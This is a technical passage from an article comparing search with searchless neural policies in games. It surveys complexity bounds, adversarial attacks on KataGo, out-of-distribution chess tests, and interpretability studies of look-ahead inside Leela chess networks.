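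They also point out that their negative results apply to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs. A transformer may handle short inputs well, and an ordinary chessboard always has 64 squares. They speculate that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If so, the parallelism that makes very large models practical to train also limits what they can compute in one pass.

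### Simple rules and complicated policies

A planner needs the rules of its environment, while a policy network has to represent which action to take in each state. In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) constructed a problem with very simple rules but a complex optimal policy.

The state is a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. With $\kappa = 2^{-H}$, the next state is

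$$f(s, 0) = 2s \bmod 1, \qquad f(s, 1) = (2s + \kappa) \bmod 1$$

where "mod 1" means dropping the whole part. The number $H$ is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. It is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where each reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as one received a step earlier. If one writes $s$ in binary, action 0 deletes the first digit and moves the others one place to the left. Action 1 does the same and then adds 1 at the $H$-th digit. The agent earns 1 whenever the first digit of the current state is 1, and action 1 has a small cost.

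When $H = 4$, $\gamma$ is 0.75 and action 1 lowers the immediate reward by about 0.21. From $s$ = 0.01100 in binary, action 0 leads to 0.1100 and action 1 leads to 0.1101. Three steps after that, the extra 1 becomes the first digit after the point and yields a reward with a discounted value of 0.32, which is more than the 0.21 lost. If the fifth digit of $s$ had already been 1, adding another would have turned it into a 0. The best policy is therefore to choose action 1 exactly when digit $H + 1$ of $s$ is 0.

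This rule is simple to state, but its graph switches between the two actions at every change in digit $H + 1$. The graph has $2^{H+1}$ pieces, or 32 for $H = 4$ and about 2.5 × 10^30 for $H = 100$. The value function is a fractal. Networks built from standard units represent functions made of straight pieces, and a network with a single hidden layer of $d$ units can represent at most $d + 1$ pieces. Dong and colleagues proved that the number of straight pieces a policy needs to earn at least 92% of the best possible reward grows exponentially with $H$. A network of fixed depth and polynomial width can't represent that many.

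The maximum number of pieces grows quickly with depth, reaching $(d+1)^L$ for a network with $L$ hidden layers of $d$ units each. Ten layers of about 1,100 units could in principle produce all 2.5 × 10^30 pieces, so the count does not rule out a fairly ordinary network even at $H = 100$. A network with about $H$ stages could also double the input number and drop the whole part at each stage until the relevant digit reached the front. This is equivalent to imagining taking action 0 $H$ times in a row and checking the reward at the end. It follows only one line of play, so by the definitions used here it is look-ahead and not search.

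Planning helps a weaker network in the same way. Dong and colleagues proved that planning $k$ steps with the rules, then using a learned value function for the rest, can multiply the number of pieces by $2^k$. In their experiments, standard algorithms failed to reach the best reward on this problem and on some randomly generated ones, even with plenty of data. Training may explain part of that failure, since deeper networks can represent the answer. The team also added a short planning step to trained agents for simulated robots, which improved their performance.

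Dong and colleagues suspect that many real problems also have simple rules and complicated policies, but they note that the reverse can happen. An environment may have many features that are hard to predict but don't affect the reward, and a policy can ignore these features even though a complete model must include them.

Guhao Feng and Han Zhong extended the comparison in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), with problems in which the rules, the best policy and the value function differ in complexity. Two simple games illustrate this. In the first, the state contains a logical formula. The agent can take half a point immediately, or set the variables one by one and earn a full point if the formula is true. A shallow circuit can represent these rules. But the best first action depends on whether any setting of the variables makes the formula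 true, and deciding this is NP-complete.

In the second game, the state contains a circuit and the agent works out its gates one at a time, earning a point if the final output is 1. The best policy is easy to represent because the agent just picks a gate whose inputs are already known. The value of the starting state equals the circuit's final output, which fixed-depth networks probably cannot compute. Policies can therefore be much simpler than value functions. In chess, however, Ruoss and colleagues' networks did better when they learned values than when they learned only the best move, so how easily a network can represent a function does not determine how well it will learn that function.

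### A game that needs memory

The comments on Demski's 2020 post contain another argument against fixed-depth networks. One commenter claimed that a transformer with access to the whole history can do anything a recurrent network can, because it can recompute whatever the recurrent network would have remembered. A second commenter thought this was false for systems with limited computing power and offered a game as a counterexample.

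Player A secretly writes down a string of bits $x$. Player B then announces a string $y$ and, after that, a string $z$. Scoring uses a fixed one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. If $f(z) = y$, player A gets the fraction of positions where $x$ and $z$ agree. Otherwise, A gets a full point.

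Player B's best strategy is to choose $z$ at random, announce $y = f(z)$ and then reveal $z$, which limits A to half a point on average. A recurrent network can do this by keeping $z$ in its memory. A transformer sees only the history, which at that stage contains $y$ but not $z$, so it would have to invert $f$ to reveal $z$.

The first commenter replied that the transformer could repeat the recurrent network's calculation. It cannot do so here, because $z$ came from random bits that the history does not record. The second commenter then noticed that if the random bits are part of the input, the transformer can recompute $z$ from them. This works for any recurrent network that uses randomness, and the commenter conceded that transformers are no worse in this respect.

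Even without the remedy, a transformer could nearly match the best result by memorizing some pairs of $z$ and $f(z)$ and picking one at random each time. If it stored 10,000 randomly chosen pairs and player A knew them all, A's best string would match about 50.4% of the bits instead of 50%. The random bits also don't remove the depth limit. A recurrent network may have done thousands of sequential steps, which a transformer with a fixed number of layers may be unable to repeat in one pass.

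The game shows the value of memory more than that of search. A search program that had not kept $z$ in memory would also fail in practice, because it might have to try up to 2^256 candidates for a 256-bit string.

### The assumptions behind the bounds

Until October 2026, many hardness results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT. This is the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some constant $c > 0$. Under a stronger version, SETH, no algorithm could do substantially better than trying all $2^n$ combinations as the conditions got longer.

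OpenAI refuted both with an algorithm whose running time is roughly

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second refutation.

Bounds that assume ETH or SETH have therefore lost their support. One such bound was that finding $k$ mutual friends among $n$ people takes about $n^k$ steps, and that the exponent cannot be reduced much. Fortnow notes that such statements may still be true, but they now need a different argument. The new algorithm does not speed up every NP problem. The travelling salesman problem, for example, still takes roughly $2^n$ steps.

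The refutation has no immediate practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm does the same work as an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then rose to 96% after the proof about adding and multiplying circuits.

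The main limits on policies and networks do not depend on ETH. The table lists the assumption behind each one, with the bound on mutual friends for contrast.

| Task | Systems that cannot do it | Assumption | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect n×n chess with no move limit | Polynomial-time programs | None | – |
| Perfect n×n chess with no move limit | Polynomial-size networks, one per board size | Polynomial-size circuits cannot solve every EXPTIME problem | Unproved |
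| General planning | Fixed-depth transformers | None | – |
| Finding whether a route exists | Fixed-depth transformers | TC⁰ ≠ L | Unproved |
| Chains of rules, linear equations | Fixed-depth transformers | TC⁰ ≠ P | Unproved |
| 92% of the best reward in the binary-digit problem | Fixed-depth networks of polynomial width | None | – |
| Best first action in the formula game | Polynomial-time programs | P ≠ NP | Unproved |
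| Best play in the one-way-function game | Policies with no record of their random choices | One-way functions exist | Unproved |
| Finding $k$ mutual friends much faster than $n^k$ | All programs | ETH | Refuted |

The assumption that one-way functions exist is stronger than P ≠ NP, since they cannot exist if P = NP and might not exist even if P ≠ NP. Even if some do exist, a particular candidate can turn out to be easy to invert. Aaronson expects AI to find algorithms that break some cryptographic systems now in use.

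### Worst cases and ordinary play

Most of these theorems concern the worst case, so a policy falls short if it fails on a single input. The hard positions in the n×n chess proof are elaborate constructions that would hardly ever arise in real games. Fortnow similarly argues that P ≠ NP could be true even if neural networks work well on all the problems people care about. Hex is PSPACE-complete on boards of arbitrary size, yet Jones's best networks matched a perfect player on small boards.

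Dong and colleagues' bound is an exception, because it concerns the average reward from a randomly chosen starting state. One-way functions are also hard to reverse on typical inputs, which is why cryptographers use them. So average performance can have provable limits, at least under the right assumptions, but both of these problems are artificial. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for the positions that occur in ordinary chess.

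Worst-case bounds also apply to search with a limited budget. AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move would run in polynomial time on a board of any size, so it could not play n×n chess perfectly either. Perfect play would require a budget that grew faster than any polynomial in the board size. The theorem therefore cannot explain why Leela is so much stronger with search than without it. Limits on network depth are more relevant, because a search can run the network hundreds of times in sequence and choose each new position based on earlier results. But no theorem shows that good play on an ordinary chessboard needs more sequential steps than one forward pass of a large network provides.

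## Where do searchless policies fail in practice, and where does search?

A program's strength varies widely between situations, which its average rating doesn't show. For example, a Go program far stronger than any human can lose to an opponent that amateurs beat.

### Deep tactics

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested BT4, a transformer from the Leela Chess Zero project, on forced-mate puzzles using its policy alone. They used 20,000 puzzles for each mate length up to four moves and 5,000 for mates in five.

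| Moves to mate | Solved | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 1 in 250 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 1 in 33 |
| 3 | 89.0% | 1 in 9 |
| 4 | 77.6% | 1 in 4.5 |
| 5 | 70.7% | 1 in 3.4 |

Chessformer, the network that Miłosz and colleagues trained further, shows a similar decline on other puzzles. Longer solutions offer more chances to make a mistake, but this explains little of the decline. If BT4 found every move as reliably as it finds a mate in one, it would find five in a row 98% of the time.

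A search program has an advantage in mating attacks because it can identify checkmate from the rules. If its tree extends far enough, it doesn't have to estimate how promising the attack is. Many moves in these attacks are also checks, which limit the opponent's legal replies and leave the program fewer to examine.

BT4 sometimes misses even a mate in one. In one position, White can mate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. When Lin and colleagues removed White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. They attribute the low original probability to the network giving too much weight to defence. A program that checked every legal move for mate would find it. Such lapses are rare enough that BT4, without search, won all five games against a human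 rated above 2100.

### Unfamiliar positions

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* tests how much of a policy's knowledge carries over to positions unlike those it was trained on. The team trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish 16's top move in 525 million positions. They first removed every position that can arise only after a pawn is promoted to another piece, such as those with three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. The network could output any move, legal or not. The team used Stockfish 17 to evaluate move quality.

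| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

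The network's grasp of the rules generalized much better than its skill. On the unusual puzzles, it made illegal moves only by moving a pinned piece, which has to stay put to shield its king. It made this mistake in 4 of the 342 positions with a pinned piece. On boards crowded with knights, it still chose a legal move 90% of the time, but almost never the best move.

Agreement with Stockfish is a harsh measure at the start of a game, when several moves are about equally good. In the shuffled starting positions, the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best 88.8% of the time, but there are only roughly 12 plausible first moves, so a random choice among them would make the top ten about 83% of the time.

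Whole games provide clearer evidence. The network played tournaments against Stockfish at the lowest five of its 21 skill levels, which add noise to the search. The tournaments covered standard chess, Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and Horde. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces.

| Game | Legal moves | Score | Place among six players |
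|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.9% | 61% | 3rd |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 36% | 5th |
| Horde | 96.0% | 15% | 6th |

Shuffling the pieces weakened the network far more than the engines, which search from whatever position they are given. But on Lichess, the network's ratings were almost the same in standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). The team suspects that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, so shuffling weakens them too. Each rating is based on 100 games, and the opponents were different.

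In Horde, the network won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. It may have won as Black by playing as it had learned to in ordinary chess, where capturing pieces is usually good, rather than by adapting to Black's new goal of capturing all of White's pieces.

### An opponent that looks for weaknesses

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to steer games towards the positions KataGo's policy handles worst, which ordinary opponents rarely do. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a network with MCTS, much as AlphaZero does. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict replies, but had no access to the weights.

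The first attack exploited how Go games end. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, a few stray enemy stones can stop an area from counting as territory. The attacker left such stones in place and got KataGo to pass too early. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then prohibited early passes and trained a second attacker.

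The second attack captures a ring of KataGo's stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it can no longer save it, and loses a large part of the board.

This cyclic attack won all 1,048 test games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which puts it well above the level of the best humans, the attack won 95.7% of games. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it searched 10 million positions per move, although this test used the version without the ban on early passing. The attacker itself loses to amateurs.

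Search helps less than one might expect because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions at the end of each branch. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe in all of them, every estimate the search compares is wrong. Search can correct the mistake only when it reaches positions close enough to the capture for the network's evaluations to change.

#### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. In the first, which KataGo's developers have used since December 2022, a small share of training games starts from positions with cyclic groups. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which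 can relate distant points directly.

| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | New cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | The same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
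| After nine rounds of training | Final attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The effect of extra search depends on the attack. One cyclic attack almost stopped working when the defender searched eight times as many positions, while others still won about half their games against far larger searches. The gift attack also weakened with more search. It tricks KataGo into giving up two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board prevents KataGo from recapturing. The trick takes only two or three moves, so the search reaches the bad outcome quickly.

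Each defence worked well against the attacks used to train it. The nine rounds of training produced a program that usually beat all the earlier attackers once it searched at least 16 positions per move. But the new attacker that won 81% of games needed less than 5% of the compute spent on the defended program. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is part of the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore these positions.

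In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator gives a more specific explanation. A group survives if it has two "eyes", enclosed empty points that the opponent cannot fill. Players often check whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more, the eye is usually false. But two eyes that fail this check can still keep a group alive if the group loops back on itself. Wu says that people usually understand this exception after a few examples, whereas a network seems to need a great many. He reports that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but he regards the underlying problem as unsolved. The size of the loop, the type of eyes and the surrounding groups can combine in too many ways for anyone to add them all to the training data.

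Newer networks may reduce the problem. *ResTNet* (2024) presents a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers and lowers the success rate of the original cyclic attack from 70% to 24%. That test reused an existing attack, so it does not show how the network would fare against an attacker trained to beat it. KataGo moved to transformers in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights in its announcement *Transformers Are Here*, but gives no results against attackers. The new design may still have the weakness, given the vision transformer's losses.

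### A changed goal

Suppose the exit of the nine-square maze moves from square 3 to square 7 while the walls stay the same. A planner given the new target searches again and finds the two-step route 1-4-7. The old policy still follows 1-2-5-6-3 and stops on square 3, four steps from the new exit.

| Square | Old policy's next square | Best next square for exit 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
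| 3 | Stop | 6 |
| 4 | 1 or 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 or 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 7 | 8 | Stop |
| 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 9 | 6 | 8 |

The old policy is reliably right only on square 5, where its preferred direction is also correct for the new exit. From square 8, which is one step from the exit, it moves in the wrong direction, and from the exit itself it moves to square 8.

Further training on exit 3 would not help, because the policy's input contains no sign that the target has changed. As with changed walls, a network that takes the exit as input can respond to the change if it was trained on enough different exits.

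A planner can fail in the same way if part of it still reflects the old goal. Suppose it looks one step ahead from square 1 and relies on the old value function for the rest. That function puts square 2 three steps from the exit and square 4 five steps away, so the planner moves to square 2. If it looks two steps ahead, it finds the new exit at square 7 and moves to square 4 instead. A program like AlphaZero would face this problem if someone changed the rules for winning but kept its value network.

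For search to work, someone also has to be able to give the planner the new goal. Standard Stockfish cannot play Horde, because its search aims at checkmate and White has no king. The tournament organisers had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports other goals.

### When search is the weaker player

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position. In a card game, a search program has to account for cards it cannot see, and a common way of handling them can make it play worse than a policy. Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, compared search with policies in Gin Rummy. Each player holds ten hidden cards, draws and discards in turn, and tries to arrange them into runs and sets.

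The policies learned mainly by playing against earlier versions of themselves. In each simulated game, or rollout, the search program dealt the unseen cards at random and played on from there. Three trained policies won between 66% and 69% of games played directly against a search with 60 rollouts per move. Both kinds of player also faced a fixed expert, which calculates the best arrangement of its own hand and then follows simple rules.

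| Player | Wins against the expert |
|---|---|
| Best trained policy | 34% |
| Search, 10 rollouts | 10% |
| Search, 60 rollouts | 21% |
| Search, 120 rollouts | 26% |
| Search that sees the hidden cards, 10 rollouts | 41% |
| Search that sees the hidden cards, 120 rollouts | 85% |

The policy needed about 0.0003 seconds per move, and the search with 60 rollouts needed one to two seconds.

Kelidari and colleagues attribute the weakness of the search to strategy fusion, an error that Frank and Basin described in 1998. A program that solves each random deal separately assumes that it can act differently in situations it will not be able to tell apart.

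Suppose a player can take a guaranteed payment of 0.7 or go on to two closed doors, one of which hides a prize of 1. The prize is equally likely to be behind either door, and the player can open only one. If a program simulates the game with the prize on the left, it opens the left door and earns 1. If it simulates the prize on the right, it opens the right door and also earns 1. It therefore values going on at 1 and refuses the payment. But the player can't see where the prize is, so going on is worth only 0.5. Running more simulations would not correct this, because each one chooses a door as if the prize's location were known. A policy trained by playing such games would receive an average of 0.5 for going on and could learn to take the payment.

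A search can avoid the error in this example by keeping one tally for each door across all the imagined cases. Each door would then average 0.5. The Gin Rummy program used a tree designed to pool results roughly this way, so strategy fusion may explain only part of its weakness. The program also dealt the unseen cards uniformly, ignoring what an opponent's discards reveal about their hand. Its results were still improving at 120 rollouts. Kelidari and colleagues suggest a stronger kind of search that works with probabilities over the hidden cards instead of solving one deal at a time.

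The difference between 26% and 85% shows that a search can make good use of the hidden cards, though it does not measure their value alone, because seeing them also removes strategy fusion. When the team retrained a policy with the opponent's hand as an additional input, the policy did no better, winning 24.7% of games against the expert, compared with 25.5% for the same kind of policy without that input. It either failed to learn how to use the cards or lacked the capacity to do so.

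Even where search works well, much of its benefit can come during training, before the agent has to act. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick and colleagues (2021) switched planning on or off at different stages in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment. They tested it on tasks including simulated robots, Atari games and Go on a small board. Planning helped most during training, where it gave the policy better targets and more useful experience. Shallow, simple searches did about as well as more elaborate ones except on the hardest reasoning tasks, and planning alone did not make the agents generalize well to new situations. How much search helps at each stage depends on the task, however, and Braun's small chess program still gained a great deal from searching during play.

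## Does a chess network that runs no search still look ahead inside?

A searchless chess network could find a sacrifice because the position resembles others from its training, or because it computes what will happen next. Researchers examine the network's activations to tell which. Most of this work is on policy networks from Leela Chess Zero, and it shows that they use information about future moves in difficult tactical positions. It is less clear whether they compare several lines of play, as internal search would require.

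### Three methods on one position

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its experiments with a knight sacrifice. White has a knight on f4, a rook on d4 and a queen on b3, and the black king is on h8 behind a pawn on h7. The knight moves to g6 with check. Black has to take it with the pawn, which opens the h-file, and the rook moves to h4 to give checkmate. These studies count each player's turn as one move, so the knight's move is the first and the rook's is the third.

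The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 100 million weights. Every layer has a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Attention heads pass information between squares, and each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of receiving and sending squares. At the end, a move's score depends only on the numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The rook cannot move to h4 yet because the knight is in the way, so if the network evaluated only the immediate move, h4 should matter no more than many other squares.

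Activation patching tests whether the network looks ahead. Researchers run the network on the original position and on a slightly altered one, in this case with a piece on h6 that would shield the king from a rook on h4. They then rerun the original position, but replace the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered run. If the probability of the knight check falls sharply, the original numbers contained information that the network needed.

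Ablation tests a particular connection. In this position, researchers can zero the attention weight a head uses to pass information from h4 to g6 and change nothing else. If the knight check becomes less likely, the network was using that connection.

Probing tests what information the network's activations contain. Researchers train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict from the activations which square the third move will land on, such as h4. An accurate probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Repeating this with an untrained network shows how accurate a probe can be without anything the network learns in training.

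### The importance of a future square

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that simple rules of thumb would probably get wrong. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and filtered them using a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 weights. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10% and the large network gave each at least 50%. To ensure the opponent had little real choice, the small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. This left 22,500 puzzles.

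A program filtered the alterations for patching in a similar way. It tried a few hundred small changes to each position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and selected one that made the large network stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the small network.

The team measured effects in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the right move. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle among the squares with no special role averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

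The most important square changes from layer to layer. In the example, it is h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. The two inputs differ at h6, and the numbers at g6 feed directly into the score of the knight check. Information about the rook's future move therefore seems to travel from h4 to g6.

One attention head in layer 12 carries much of this information. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight passes information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting this one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

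The team also found 78 heads that mostly connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In puzzles with longer solutions, they stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of that move's target square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network apparently computes what a piece would attack from a square it has not yet reached.

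The probe used the activations of two squares at a time. Let $h_y$ be the activations of square $y$ and $h_1$ those of the first move's target square. The probe gives each square the score

$$h_y^\top M h_1 + c$$

where training sets the matrix $M$ and the constant $c$, and predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score. After layer 12 it was right in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained network. Such high accuracy is possible only because the filter removed puzzles in which the third move depends on the opponent's choice.

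The filter also left a larger share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, up from 47% to 83%. The reply usually lands there because it captures a sacrificed piece. All the effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere, and there the single weight in the layer-12 head mattered less than the rest of the head. The evidence is therefore strongest for sacrifices, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test for search.

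### Longer lines and rival lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles. Probes predicted the fifth move's target square less accurately than the third's. For the seventh move, which is the solver's fourth, accuracy was low but higher than on an untrained network. Patching the fifth move's square also affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

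Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In the knight sacrifice, the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4, a pattern Cruz writes as AAC. The layer-12 head responds strongly to this pattern, less strongly when all three squares differ (ABC), and hardly at all when the second and third moves share a square (ACC). The order of response strength is the same for moves one to three and moves three to five. The network seems to use one mechanism at several depths, much as a search program runs the same code at every level of its tree.

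But the mechanism also depends on the kind of tactic, whereas a search program would treat all these tactics alike. The layer-12 head matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in other puzzles. When the first three moves land on three different squares, no single head has a strong effect.

Cruz then looked for signs that the network considers more than one line. The test used 609 positions with two lines, A and B, whose first moves were roughly equally good and each got a probability of about one half from the network. Patching the target square of B's third move often made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. The network therefore uses information about the later moves of both lines.

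This does not show that the network compares the lines internally, because the probabilities must add up to 1 even if it evaluates each line separately. Suppose the first moves of A and B both have a raw score of 2, so each has a probability of 50%. If patching lowers B's score to 1, A's probability rises to 73%, although A's score is still 2. To show an internal comparison, an experiment would have to find that damaging B changes A's raw score or the activations that produce it. Cruz found that the layer-12 head passes information back along each line separately, which fits independent evaluation.

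### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined how the network's preferred move changes from layer to layer. They used a method called the logit lens, in which they switched off every layer after a chosen one and used the network's normal output stage to turn the remaining activations into move probabilities. They then had the resulting policies play a tournament. The table also shows each policy's move in the knight-sacrifice position, where Ng6+ is the winning check. Layers are numbered 0 to 14.

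| Last layer used | Elo | Most probable move | Probability of Ng6+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, input only | 351 | Ne6 | 9.8% |
| 0 | 609 | Qg8+ | 0.5% |
| 5 | 993 | Rc4 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 1082 | Ng6+ | 16.2% |
| 11 | 1117 | Ng6+ | 35.3% |
| 12 | 1356 | Ng6+ | 53.1% |
| 13 | 1670 | Ng6+ | 33.2% |
| 14, full network | 2268 | Ng6+ | 70.7% |

Layers 6 to 10 add 89 Elo points to the network's playing strength, while the last three layers add 1,151. The steep rise begins at layer 12, where the head that Jenner and colleagues identified passes information back to the first move's square. Look-ahead may contribute to the rise, but much else changes in these layers. The middle layers may also compute useful information that the output stage cannot yet use, so their low ratings do not mean that they contribute little.

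The right move sometimes becomes the most probable one in a middle layer, but another move overtakes it in a later layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these cases forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the full network solved. They also required the network to find the solver's later moves once it was given the right first move, which excluded combinations it could not follow at all. Forgotten puzzles also occurred in four other Leela networks.

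The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. About three quarters of the correct first moves are checks, and a similar share are captures. The full network chooses a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

#### Does look-ahead fail?

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three kinds of test on the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same sequence of important squares. A probe found the third move's target square in up to 79% of these puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones. Patching that square had an unusually large effect in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test.

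They also checked whether look-ahead had produced the right answer before it disappeared. They used 2,068 puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the right move was still the most probable after layer 13. Cutting the key weight in the layer-12 head changed the most probable move in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights together. Cutting both the key weight and the corresponding weight in a layer-13 head changed it in 44.4%.

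Look-ahead therefore helped the network find many of these solutions. In the remaining cases, the information may have taken another route through the network, or simpler cues may have been enough for it to rank the right move first.

#### A preference for safe play

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move is still the most probable after the attention part of the last layer and loses first place only in the final processing of each square. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the cause of this late reversal is a general preference for safe moves, which helps the network in ordinary games but hurts it when the best move is a sacrifice.

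To test this, they used measures of king safety and threats from Stockfish 8. For a measure $c$, let $\Delta c_m$ be the change that move $m$ causes and $\pi(m)$ the move's probability. The average change

$$\sum_m \pi(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

shows how strongly a policy favours that measure. If a move that improves king safety by 20 points has a probability of 0.75 and one that worsens it by 20 has a probability of 0.25, the average is +10. Early and middle layers tend to favour attacking the opponent. Later layers put increasing weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

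The team then calculated which change to the activations would make the full network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and applied it after layer 13. This technique, called steering, recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the solving rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the steering strength that worked best on this set, the network solved 519 additional puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. Changes in random directions helped far less.

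In the general set, steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, so a more aggressive policy will find more of them even if it had not computed the answer beforehand. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles still suggests that a solution already present in the network is easier to recover. Solving more puzzles also doesn't necessarily mean playing better chess, since a preference for safe moves often helps in ordinary games.

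The training target would have been correct for these sacrifices. Leela's policy learns to reproduce the visit counts of a tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move. But such positions were probably too rare to change a preference that usually works. The last layer also helps on puzzles the network already solved, where the full Leela engine did better with that layer's policy than with the previous layer's.

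### Separate pathways for separate moves

Heads and squares are fairly coarse units, since one head can serve several purposes. Lin and colleagues broke the computation of BT4, a stronger Leela network, into smaller parts by training replacements for its layers. These replacements express each computation as a sum of simple features, with only 30 of 16,384 active on any square. The researchers removed features one at a time to see which ones changed a move's probability and how the features affected each other. They call the resulting map of a move's most influential features a reasoning pathway.

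In the knight-sacrifice position, the pathway for the knight check includes features at h4 that represent an attack by the rook. Later features pass this information to g6. The pathway also includes the black pawn's ability to capture on g6, so it contains elements of all three moves. This result, from a different network and a different method, supports the earlier finding.

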